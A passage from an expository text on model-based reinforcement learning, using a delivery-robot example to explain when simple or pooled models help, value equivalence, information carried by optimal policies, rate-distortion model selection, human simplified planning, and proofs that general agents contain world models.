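With the separate model, the robot takes the shortcut on a floor only if both trials there succeeded. On an ordinary floor, both trials succeed with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so the robot wrongly takes the corridor with probability 0.51 and loses 0.51 × 0.2 = 0.102 on average. On the tenth floor, it wrongly takes the shortcut with probability 0.45² = 0.2025 and loses 0.2025 × 0.05 = 0.010 on average. The expected loss over all floors is 0.9 × 0.102 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.093, five times as much as with the pooled model.

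With 200 trials per floor, the pooled model almost always leads to the shortcut, so its loss is 0.005. The separate model almost never leads to the wrong choice on the ordinary floors. On the tenth floor, the probability that more than 100 of the 200 trials succeed is 0.07, so the separate model's loss is 0.1 × 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.0003.

| Trials per floor | Expected loss, pooled model | Expected loss, separate model |
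|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.093 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

The result for two trials depends partly on the robot being cautious when there is a tie. If it tosses a coin instead, the pooled model still does clearly better, with a loss of 0.014 compared with 0.056.

The pooled model is false however much data the robot collects, but it helps at first because it averages out the noise. With two trials, the estimate for an ordinary floor has a standard error of 0.32, which is larger than the 0.2 gap between 0.7 and the threshold of 0.5. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and the true average of 0.675 is 0.175 above the threshold.

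### Choosing the level of detail from the data

A robot in a new building can't know that 25 or so trials per floor is the point at which to switch. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it a method. A state abstraction sorts the states into groups and treats all states in a group alike, so the pooled model puts all ten floors in one group. For an abstraction h, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

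(2/(1 − γ)²) × (Appr + Estm),

where

Appr = ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ)) and Estm = (R_max/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2|h(S)||A|/δ) / (2n_h)).

The approximation error, Appr, measures how inaccurately the groups describe their members. Its terms ε_R and ε_T are the errors the model would still have with unlimited data. The estimation error, Estm, comes from having little data. In this term, |h(S)| is the number of groups, and n_h is the number of samples for the group-action pair with the fewest. Coarser abstractions have a larger approximation error and a smaller estimation error.

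The agent can calculate the estimation error but not the approximation error, because that depends on the true environment. Their algorithm therefore starts with the coarse model, calculates the value of each action, and then recalculates these values by looking one step ahead with the fine model's data. If any value changes by at least twice the fine model's estimation error, it switches to the fine model. The resulting guarantee is as good as that of the better abstraction, up to a factor that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), even if neither abstraction is exact. The method also works for a longer series of abstractions if the agent goes through them from coarse to fine.

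On the ten floors, this test makes the robot switch to the separate model too late. The tenth floor's success rate is 0.225 below the average. With δ = 0.05, twice the estimation error falls below 0.225 only after about 310 trials per floor, although the separate model is already better after 30. At 200 trials the robot would usually still be using the pooled model and losing 0.005 instead of 0.0003. The extra loss is small in this building, but the guarantee does not identify the best time to switch.

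The robot can also blend the two models. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, study an agent that faces a series of related tasks with m samples of each action in each state. For each new task it estimates the transition probabilities as

α × (average from earlier tasks) + (1 − α) × (frequencies in this task), with α = 1/(σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1),

where t is the number of the task and σ is the most that any task's probabilities differ from the common average. If we treat each floor as a task, σ is 0.225. On the tenth floor with two trials, α is 0.90, so the robot relies almost entirely on the other floors. With 200 trials α is 0.08, and it relies on the floor's own record.

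In a ten-state example, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the agent the true average across tasks as its prior. The more weight the agent put on this prior, the less it lost and the further ahead it could usefully plan. So a good prior can replace data and reduce the need for a short planning horizon. This prior helps because it is close to the truth about each task, whether or not it is simple.

### Confidence and caution

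Economists have found similar effects in people and firms that choose between models. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) describes an auction for an asset, such as a firm, that is worth more to a buyer who can better predict some quantity. The bidders all see the same data and update by Bayes' rule, but they disagree about which variables matter. Each bids what the asset would be worth if their own model were right, so the most confident bidder wins.

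A bidder's expected error has two parts: the noise they think no model could remove, and their uncertainty about their own model's coefficients. Suppose 100 variables matter, and Dr. A's model uses one of them while Dr. B's uses all 100. After five observations, Dr. A has a fair idea of her one coefficient and Dr. B knows little about his 100, so Dr. A expects a smaller error and wins. With more data, Dr. A notices that her model leaves a lot unexplained, and Dr. B wins instead.

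Montiel Olea and colleagues simulated auctions among 63 equally confident bidders, one for every possible selection from six variables, of which five mattered. The researchers prove that with a single observation, a bidder using one variable always wins, whatever the true relationship is. As the data grew to 50 observations, larger but still incomplete models won in turn, and then the true model won most often. The model with the useless sixth variable kept winning some auctions.

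These results are about confidence, not success. When data are scarce, the winner is often overconfident because her model doesn't account for the variables she left out. If everyone knows how large the noise is, Dr. A never learns from her poor fit. In that case, for any model and any amount of data, some smaller model inspires more confidence. A market can therefore favour small models whether or not they help their owners. On the ten floors, by contrast, the robot with the pooled model does earn more.

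Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, describe decision makers who could use a rule that responds to every detail they observe, but choose a coarser one because they want conclusions that hold up whatever process produced the data. How coarse the rule is depends mainly on how much data they have. In the ten-floor building, a robot with one rule for all floors compares two policies, while a robot with a separate rule for each floor compares 1,024. Two trials per floor are enough to judge two policies fairly well, but far too few to judge 1,024.

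### Environments that suit small models

The pooled model did well because nine of the ten floors were alike. If the shortcut succeeded with probability 0.7 on five floors and 0.2 on the other five, the average would be 0.45. With two trials per floor, the robot would lose 0.11 with the pooled model and 0.057 with the separate one. The pooled model also did well because the trials were noisy. If each floor's shortcut either always worked or never did, the robot would learn which from one trial per floor, and pooling could only hurt.

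Situations can also share structure without being alike. In a factored environment, the state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others. Suppose a room has ten on-off switches that change independently, so it has 1,024 possible states. If the robot watches the room for 2,000 steps, it sees each state about twice, but it sees each switch in each position about 1,000 times. A model that treats the switches separately needs only 20 probabilities and is exactly right, so the robot loses no accuracy by using the smaller model.

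In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) tested how much agents gain from such structure. Each agent used a neural network to learn the values of actions. One agent trained this network on stored experiences (experience replay), while others learned a model and trained the network on experiences the model generated. A simple model predicted each feature of the next state separately. More flexible latent-variable models could also represent correlations between features. The factored environments included randomly generated mazes and a grid in which the agent has to switch on all the buttons.

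With a million steps of experience, both the simple model and the better flexible model clearly beat replay in the harder mazes and button grids. With 100,000 steps, the simple model's lead over replay grew, while the flexible model got much worse. Young and colleagues suggest that the simple model needs less data because it can represent fewer possibilities, and that those possibilities are enough when the features change separately. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate simplicity. But a control experiment supports the explanation. In an open grid where every position has its own unrelated code, there is no structure to learn, and the simple model fell further behind replay as the grid grew.

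A smaller test showed where the gain comes from. All the agents saw every move in 3 × 3 mazes with one wall, but in some two-wall mazes they saw only the moves along the path to the goal. The agent with replay learned the wrong action in at least one cell, because it had never seen what the other actions did there. The agents with a model worked out what those actions would do, since the result of a move depends only on the agent's position and whether there is a wall ahead.

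In a third factored environment, the agent did even better with learned models than with a perfect one. It had to press up to nine buttons in the right order before it got any reward, and with nine buttons, random presses succeed about once in 387 million attempts. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward for getting close to the right order, which helped the agent improve gradually as it explored. Partly trained models worked best. Young and colleagues warn that the same kind of error would do harm in other environments.

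### A rare and costly exception

Small models are most dangerous when they leave out a detail that is rare but can lead to a very large loss. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a warning sign stands at the shortcut because a lift shaft behind it is open. A robot that takes the shortcut that day falls in, a loss equal to 1,000 deliveries. The pooled model leaves out the sign. After 20 trials, there is a 98% chance that the robot has never seen the sign, so it will probably take the shortcut and lose an average of about 1 delivery a day, 200 times the 0.005 lost through pooling before.

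With more data, the robot would probably meet the sign (the probability is 86% after 2,000 trials), but it can't learn what happens behind the sign without falling. The test for choosing an abstraction doesn't solve this either. Jiang and colleagues define a model's error by its worst state, so their bound counts the sign in full, however rarely it appears. But if the robot has no trials with the sign, the fine model's estimation error is infinite, so the test can't reject the coarse model and the robot keeps ignoring the sign.

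A separate model would at least treat the sign as a situation for which the robot has no evidence. The robot's safety would then depend on what it does by default. On the ten floors, it took the corridor unless the evidence favoured the shortcut, and the same rule would save it here, but a robot that assumed unfamiliar shortcuts usually work would fall in.

A coarse rule can also be the safe one. Al-Najjar and Pai note that their decision makers may choose coarser rules when the stakes are higher. A robot that never takes the shortcut on any floor follows the simplest possible policy and loses 0.18 a day, less than a fifth of what it loses with the pooled model in this building.

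## What a model can omit when the goal is fixed

The pooled model of the ten floors left out a difference that affected the reward, so the robot lost a little reward no matter how much data it had. If a detail doesn't affect the reward, an agent with a fixed goal can leave it out without losing anything, and the resulting model may be much simpler than the environment.

### Value equivalence

Suppose the delivery robot spends every night in one of two parking bays, one with red walls and one with blue. Each morning, from either bay, it can go north for an expected reward of 0.47 or south for 0.35. Each evening a caretaker tosses a coin to decide where it parks. This is an MDP with two states and two actions, where each step is one day and the discount factor is 0.9.

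The robot's model has the rewards right, but in the model the robot parks in the red bay every night. Whether this error matters depends on how a planner uses the model. To find the value of a policy π, a planner starts with any guess v about the value of each state and repeatedly improves it. One improvement, a Bellman update, replaces v(s) with

T_π v(s) = (expected reward in s under π) + γ × (expected value of v in the next state).

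Repeated updates converge to the policy's true value, v_π, whatever the first guess was.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should tell models apart only by the updates it will use them for. They call two models value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

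where T_π is the update in one model and T̃_π the update in the other.

For the policy "always north", the update is 0.47 + 0.9 × (½v(red) + ½v(blue)) in the building and 0.47 + 0.9 × v(red) in the robot's model. The two updates are equal for every v that gives both bays the same value. The same is true of "always south", so the false model is equivalent to the building for these two policies and these functions.

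The robot can also merge the bays into a single state, "parked". In the merged model, going north every day is worth 0.47/(1 − 0.9) = 4.7 and going south every day is worth 3.5, as in the building. The merger loses nothing because each action has the same expected reward in both bays and leads back to the merged state. Looking at the walls could not help the robot either, since its expected reward on any day is at most 0.47.

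### Why the set of adequate models shrinks

The model is no longer equivalent if V also includes a function that equals 1 in the red bay and 0 in the blue one. For "always north", the update with this function gives 0.47 + 0.45 = 0.92 in the building and 0.47 + 0.90 = 1.37 in the robot's model.

A model of the caretaker consists of four probabilities of parking in the red bay, one for each action from each bay. The table shows how many of these the robot could set to any value without losing equivalence.

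| Policies | Functions | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|
| Always north | Those with equal values for both bays | 4 |
| Always north | All | 2 |
| Always north, always south | All | 0 |

Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can only remove models from the set. The true model always remains, and it is the only one left when all policies and all functions are included. A model that gives the right updates for two functions also gives the right update for any weighted sum of them, so one function for each state and one policy for each action are enough to single out the true model, if they are suitably independent. With p independent policies and k independent functions, the number of free parameters is at most |S|(|S||A| − pk). For ten states and four actions, this bound reaches zero at four policies and ten functions.

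If several models give the same results for the calculations the agent will make, a preference for simplicity carries no risk. The agent can pick the model that is easiest to store or learn.

Grimm and colleagues prove that when an agent must choose from a limited set of models, the one with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even if the set contains one that is. Suppose a screen in the lobby shows one of eight adverts each day in a fixed order, and a rota there lists the 20% of days on which the door is shut. The robot has room to learn only one of these patterns. Learning the adverts saves 3 bits a day in describing what it sees, and learning the rota saves 0.72. A robot that maximises likelihood learns the adverts and still earns 0.47. Learning the rota would let it go south on the right days and earn 0.54.

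### Getting only the values right

A planner that has finished its updates is left with the values of policies, and other functions no longer matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore drop the set of functions from the definition. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value of π in the model and v_π its value in the environment. They reach this condition by comparing the results of k updates instead of one and letting k grow without limit.

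If the condition holds for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), planning in the model gives a policy that is optimal in the environment. To see why, let π̃ be the best policy in the model and π* the best in the environment. π̃ is worth at least as much as π* in the model. Each policy has the same values in the model as in the environment, so π̃ is also worth at least as much as π* in the environment.

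This condition can be less strict than the original one. If the robot stayed in its bay forever after today's delivery, both bays would be worth 0 under every policy. The model could then put the robot in either bay, while ordinary value equivalence with all functions would still require the right probability for each bay.

But a detail that looks irrelevant can matter if Π includes odd enough policies. In the original building, where the robot works every day, the policy "north from the red bay, south from the blue one" has true values of 4.16 from the red bay and 4.04 from the blue. In the model that always parks in the red bay, the values are 4.70 and 4.58, so this model fails the condition when Π contains all deterministic policies. Planning with it still produces the optimal policy, which is to go north every day. The condition is therefore sufficient for good planning but not necessary.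 Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent cannot safely relax it without further information, because a policy left out of Π might be the only optimal one.

The idea also connects to MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games by planning with a learned model. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper bound on the model's errors about values. A change to MuZero based on this connection slightly improved its performance on Atari games.

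This depends on the goal staying fixed. If someone later rewarded the robot for parking in the blue bay, the merged model would be useless for that task.

### How much an optimal policy reveals

Merging the bays worked in the two-bay building because they had exactly the same consequences. In an environment picked at random, no two states would have exactly the same consequences. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) quantifies how much an optimal agent's behaviour must reflect such an environment.

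Consider environments with n states and m actions, and suppose an observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities. The observer then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the state. The mutual information between the policy and the environment is the average number of bits by which this reduces the observer's uncertainty. Harwood and colleagues prove that it is exactly

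n log₂ m bits

for any reward that is not the same in every state. The result holds for discounted rewards, for average rewards over an unlimited time, and for total rewards over a fixed number of steps (with a minor condition if there is only one step).

With ten states and four actions, the policy takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits to store. The environment has 40 combinations of state and action, each with probabilities for ten next states that must add up to 1, so it has 40 × 9 = 360 free parameters. Storing each one to ten bits of precision would take 3,600 bits.

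The proof has three steps:

- Ties almost never happen. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth (analytic) function of the transition probabilities, and it is not zero everywhere, because one can construct an environment in which one policy does better. The zeros of such a function have no volume. Almost every environment therefore has a single optimal policy.
- All policies are optimal equally often. Take any two policies and an environment where one of them is optimal. In every state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. The other policy now moves through the states exactly as the optimal one did before. Every competing policy also has a counterpart with the same value as before, so the other policy is optimal in the new environment. Swapping numbers in a list does not change volumes, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the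 environments.
- There are mⁿ deterministic policies. Learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities to a share of 1/mⁿ of the original volume, a gain of log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

For ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, each optimal in about one environment in a million.

If an agent works out its policy from a model, the model must carry at least this much information about the environment, because planning cannot add any. The theorem doesn't restrict the form of this information, which the agent could also store as a table of actions, with no model. It covers only optimal policies without memory, for agents that observe the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

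The figure is the same whichever reward the agent pursues. A robot needs 20 bits whether it wants to reach one particular room or has a different reward for each of ten rooms. Under a uniform prior, the choice in every state affects the reward in almost every environment, so even a robot with a modest goal must account for what its actions do in every state.

### What a simplicity prior changes

A uniform prior treats regular and irregular environments alike, which a simplicity prior does not. For any prior, the information is the entropy of the optimal policy. This follows because the environment determines the optimal policy (given a fixed rule for breaking ties), so an observer who knew the environment would have no uncertainty left about the policy. If policy i is optimal with probability qᵢ, then

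information = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …) ≤ n log₂ m.

The two sides are equal only if all policies are equally likely to be optimal, so a prior that makes some policies more likely than others brings the figure below n log₂ m.

Suppose the ten states are floors of a building and the four actions are buttons. The prior gives a weight of ½ to regular buildings, in which the same button is best on every floor, with each of the four equally likely. It spreads the other ½ uniformly over all possible buildings. Specifying the best button for every floor takes 1 bit for the kind of building, plus 2 bits if it is regular or 20 if it is not. The average is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 20 = 12 bits. If regular buildings had a weight of 99%, the average would be about 2.3 bits.

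Because each prior corresponds to a code, a robot with the 50–50 prior can store its policy in 3 bits if the building is regular and 21 bits if it is not. Compared with the uniform prior, this saves 17 bits in a regular building and uses one more bit in any other.

But some priors that favour simple environments don't reduce this figure. Harwood and colleagues prove that it stays at n log₂ m if the prior does not change when someone relabels the actions separately in each state. For example, a prior could strongly favour buildings with one good button and three nearly useless ones on each floor. If it assigns the same probability to every choice of good buttons, the policy still carries 20 bits. A prior based on description length usually breaks this symmetry, because "press button 1 on every floor" is shorter than a list of ten different buttons. Only regularities in which action is best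 reduce what the agent needs to know.

### Choosing a model within a budget

An agent may lack the capacity to hold all the information an optimal policy requires, or may accept slightly worse performance to save effort. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats this as a compression problem. It uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much a message can shrink if the receiver tolerates some errors.

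Suppose the robot passes eight junctions, four of them ten times a day and the other four once a day. At each junction, one of two turnings is correct, with equal probability, and a wrong turn wastes a minute. A complete model takes 8 bits. If the robot stores only the correct turnings for the four junctions it passes most often and guesses at the others, it needs 4 bits and loses 4 × ½ = 2 minutes a day on average. If it stores only the other four, it also needs 4 bits but loses 20 minutes a day on average.

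The robot's designer can therefore ask for the simplest model that loses at most two minutes, or for the best model that fits into 4 bits. Storing whole junctions, the answer to both is the model with the four busy ones. (A compression that involves chance can do slightly better, and the theoretical minimum for a loss of two minutes is about 3.8 bits.)

For an MDP, Arumugam and Van Roy measure the distortion of a model by its largest squared error in a Bellman update, over all states and over chosen sets of policies and functions. A distortion of zero is value equivalence. The rate-distortion function is then

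R(D) = the smallest mutual information between the environment and a model whose expected distortion is at most D.

Their algorithm, Value-equivalent Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), runs in episodes of H steps. The agent starts with a prior over environments and repeats these steps:

1. From its current beliefs, it calculates the compression that keeps the least information about the environment while keeping the expected distortion within D.
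2. It draws one environment at random from its beliefs.
3. It compresses that environment into a simpler model.
4. It plans the best policy for the simpler model and follows it for one episode.
5. It updates its beliefs about the environment with Bayes' rule.

Without the compression, VSRL is posterior sampling, an older method in which the agent keeps trying to learn every detail of the environment. A VSRL agent still holds beliefs about the full environment, and only what it tries to learn is simpler.

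Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the expected regret over K episodes, averaged over the prior, is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D,

where R(D) is calculated from the prior. The first term is the price of learning the simplified model. Γ is an upper limit on the ratio between the squared regret in an episode, measured in that model, and the information the agent gains about it. If this ratio is limited, the agent can lose much only in episodes that teach it much, and there are only R(D) units of information to gain. The second term is the price of simplification. Each Bellman update can be wrong by about √D, and the errors add up over H steps and count twice, as with the simulation lemma.

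The other form of the bound starts from the agent's capacity. If the agent can acquire and retain only R units of information, and D(R) is the smallest expected distortion possible with that much, the regret is at most

√(Γ K R) + 2KH√D(R).

Suppose each episode has H = 10 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Let Γ be 100, roughly what a comparison with earlier bounds suggests. An exactly equivalent model requires 1,000 units of information, and a simplified one with √D = 0.01 requires 100. Dividing the bound by K gives the maximum average loss per episode, out of a possible 10.

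| Episodes | Exactly equivalent model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.16 | 1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The simplified model has the better guarantee for about the first 1.2 million episodes. After that, its fixed loss of 0.2 per episode adds up to more than the loss the agent avoided during learning. The pooled model in the ten-floor building also performed better at first, but here the designer sets the permitted loss in advance.

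The guarantee improves if distortion measures only errors in the values of actions under the optimal policy. The agent then doesn't need to learn how policies it will never use would perform, and the bound for an exact model grows with the square root of the number of states instead of with the number itself.

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the method with an environment made of N smaller ones that run side by side, where the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. They expect that an agent could ignore all but the first few. This is not guaranteed, because small rewards from many ignored environments can add up. With N = 1,000, the first hundred can give a combined reward of up to 5.2 per step, and the other nine hundred up to 2.3. If the maximum reward fell as 1/2ⁿ instead, the first ten would account for at least 99.9% of the combined maximum.

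The bounds also assume that a finite Γ exists, which Arumugam and Van Roy do not prove. The agent must find the best compression again before every episode, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to do this in large environments. An agent with little computing power could therefore find it harder to choose the simple model than to use a detailed one.

### How people simplify a maze

People also seem to choose what to leave out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested this with mazes on a computer screen. Participants moved a dot to a goal around blue obstacles, all of which they could see. In the theory, a person plans with a construal, a simplified version of the maze that includes only some of the obstacles. The value of a construal c is

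VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles included. Each step also costs 1, so including an obstacle pays only if it saves more than one step.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, only two of which affect the best route, and this route takes twelve steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues use, the steps subtract 11.4 from the score, and each obstacle in the construal subtracts 1 more. A construal with all seven obstacles scores −18.4, and one with the two relevant obstacles scores −13.4. If a person leaves out every obstacle and the plan runs into one, the dot never reaches the goal and the score is about −100.

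In the initial experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which Ho and colleagues rescaled to 0–1. The theory's predictions, made in advance, matched the ratings fairly well. When the predicted probability that a construal included an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.13 higher on average. The relation also held when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, so they had to plan the whole route first.

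To test whether people simply notice what is close to their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but essential for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted both their accuracy and confidence.

Ho and colleagues used two control groups to test other explanations. In one, 88 people saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped to predict the planners' memories after accounting for what these groups remembered. In a further experiment, participants had to hover over hidden obstacles with the mouse to see them, and they tended to inspect the ones the theory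 predicted they would. The researchers also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including distance from the path and traces of an ordinary search through possible moves. On all nine measures, removing the theory's predictions caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

These experiments are good evidence that people represent a task selectively and that usefulness for planning affects what they include. They are weaker evidence that people strike the optimal balance. To find the best construal, the researchers' program tries all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of the obstacles, plans with each and tests the plan in the real maze. This takes far more computation than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues offer the calculation as a standard for comparison and leave open how people find a good construal.

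Later work suggests that people use a rougher method. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ho's data, ran a new eye-tracking experiment, and found that attention spills over from relevant obstacles to irrelevant ones nearby. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its closest neighbours too, and less aware of distant obstacles. A revised theory, which averages the prediction for each obstacle with those for obstacles within three squares, fitted the awareness ratings better than the original theory in all three data sets. In the new experiment, the improvement appeared only in mazes whose relevant obstacles lay on both sides. When they lay mostly on one side, people's awareness was closer to the original theory's optimum.

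Participants also solved mazes faster when their awareness differed more from that optimum. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that the layout of the mazes may explain this, since people were faster when the relevant obstacles lay on one side. Performance was close to perfect, with 95% of mazes solved in under 20 seconds, so we can learn little from these mazes about how much a good simplification helps. It might help more in real tasks with hundreds of possible details, but nobody could check every subset of those details.

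### Simple for a goal

All these results favour models that are simple relative to a goal, which need not be short descriptions of the world. Ho's formula penalises length, as the MDL rule does, and Ho and colleagues liken the number of obstacles to the length of a program. But the formula weighs length against reward rather than against fit to the data, as MDL does.

A simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world can favour the wrong action if the agent doesn't merge hypotheses that are equivalent for its goal. Suppose the robot has one 10-bit hypothesis that the door is open today, and 64 hypotheses of 15 bits each that a contractor has shut it, which differ only in who the contractor was. A robot that plans with the shortest hypothesis assumes the door is open and goes north. But the other 64 have a total weight of 64 × 2⁻¹⁵ = 2⁻⁹, twice that of the shortest. The contractor's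 name takes six bits and doesn't affect the reward. Without it, "a contractor has shut the door" takes nine bits and is the simpler hypothesis. The door is open with probability 1/3, so north is worth 0.20 and south 0.35, and the robot should go south.

A goal can also require a complicated model of a simple world. Suppose a robot rides a lift in a tower with 100 floors, where one button takes it up a floor (and from the top back to the bottom) and another keeps it where it is. The lift's behaviour has a very short description. If the robot earns a reward on every even floor, it can merge the floors into two states in its model, even and odd. If the rewarded floors follow no pattern, it can't merge any of them and needs all 100 states.

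## What a model must contain when goals are many or may change

The more goals an agent has to serve, the less its world model can safely leave out. A robot that earns rewards on even floors can reduce a 100-floor tower to two states, odd and even. If someone then asks it to fetch a parcel from floor 37, that model is no use, because all odd floors are the same state in it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by reacting to it without an internal model. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt prove a limit to this claim. If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the transition probabilities of its environment can be worked out from its choices alone.

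### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of success on each of them is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

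Suppose an engineer wants to find out what such a robot has learned about the north door, which is open at random on 80% of days. She gives it the goal of either turning left first and then getting through the door at most k times in ten attempts, or turning right first and then getting through more than k times. The robot has to make all ten attempts, so its only choice is which way to turn first, and that turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

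The chance of getting through at most seven times is 0.32, and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore turns right for every k up to 7 and left from k = 8. The engineer raises k from 0 until the robot turns left, calls that value k*, and estimates the probability as k*/10 = 0.8. She can do the same for every combination of state, action and next state.

A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong point. If δ = 0.6, it may turn left as early as k = 7, because its 0.32 chance of success is more than 40% of the 0.68 it could have had. It may also wait until k = 9, so the estimate can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9.

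In general, let X be the number of successes in N attempts, each with probability p. At the switch, the probabilities of X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, then gives |k* − Np| ≤ √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)). Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first turn uses one, so N attempts require a depth of n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate p̂:

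|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.13 at depth 21 (ten attempts) and 0.013 at depth 2,001 (a thousand attempts). With δ = 0.9, the limits at the same depths are 0.40 and 0.04. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success rate must reflect its environment accurately if it does so for very long goals.

The bound is weak for rare events. Suppose that, as in the building with the open lift shaft, a warning sign stands at the shortcut on one day in 1,000. With 500 attempts, the chance of never meeting the sign is 0.61, so even a perfect robot bets on "never". A robot whose model left out the sign would make the same choices as the perfect robot for every k. An agent can therefore be competent at these goals without knowing about a rare and costly exception.

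### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that none of this applies to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to reach each set of target states. A robot at the north door whose goal is to be on the other side at the next step should try the door, whether it is open on 1% or 99% of days.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities, so the agent's choices put no limit on any single probability. When actions have different effects, the agent's choices can still show which of two actions is better, so an optimal policy carries information about the environment even when its goal is immediate.

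Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the average failure rate was low. The agents planned with explicit models, though, so the experiment tests whether the method can extract a model, not whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

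### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that chooses at random can hide some of what it knows. If the robot tosses a coin for its first turn, it has a 50% chance of success at every either-or goal, which is at least half the best possible chance. We therefore can't learn anything about the door from a failure rate of ½.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the theorem survives if δ is below ½. With N attempts, the error is at most

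√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For the door with δ = 0.1, this is 0.32 after ten attempts and 0.018 after a thousand. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as in the original bound, but the constants are worse.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as "find the door shut once" or "find it open seven times in a row". For the north door, their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8⁷ = 0.21, so a perfect robot chooses the seven open days. If the engineer asks for eight open days, the probability falls to 0.17, and the robot chooses the single closure. From these two choices, the engineer can infer that the door is open on between 79.7% and 81.2% of days. With these goals, the error shrinks like (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n, and the number of goals the agent must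 master grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's failure rate, averaged over the test goals, be low. For one choice of the constants, the average error is at most 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/N, where δ̄ is the average failure rate. If δ̄ is 1%, an error of 0.015 may remain however long the goals are, because the agent can fail completely at a few of them.

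Cifuentes's result also extends to agents that cannot see the full state, even to a robot whose sensors show the same reading everywhere. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. Only the robot's first turn requires any knowledge. After that, it can wander at random until it has made its ten attempts, and it may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a robot that always saw the same thing could be optimal while knowing nothing about the building.

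For goals about observations, Nayebi shows that an agent with low average regret must distinguish two histories in its memory if they lead to clearly different odds for something the goals test. With the Wednesday timetable, for example, the robot has to keep track of the weekday.

### Certifying one transition at a time

No real agent is equally good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent has no memory and is not perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deep enough goal at which it does worse. This can happen because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that reaches 99% of the best success rate on each of 100 independent stages reaches only 37% of the best rate overall.

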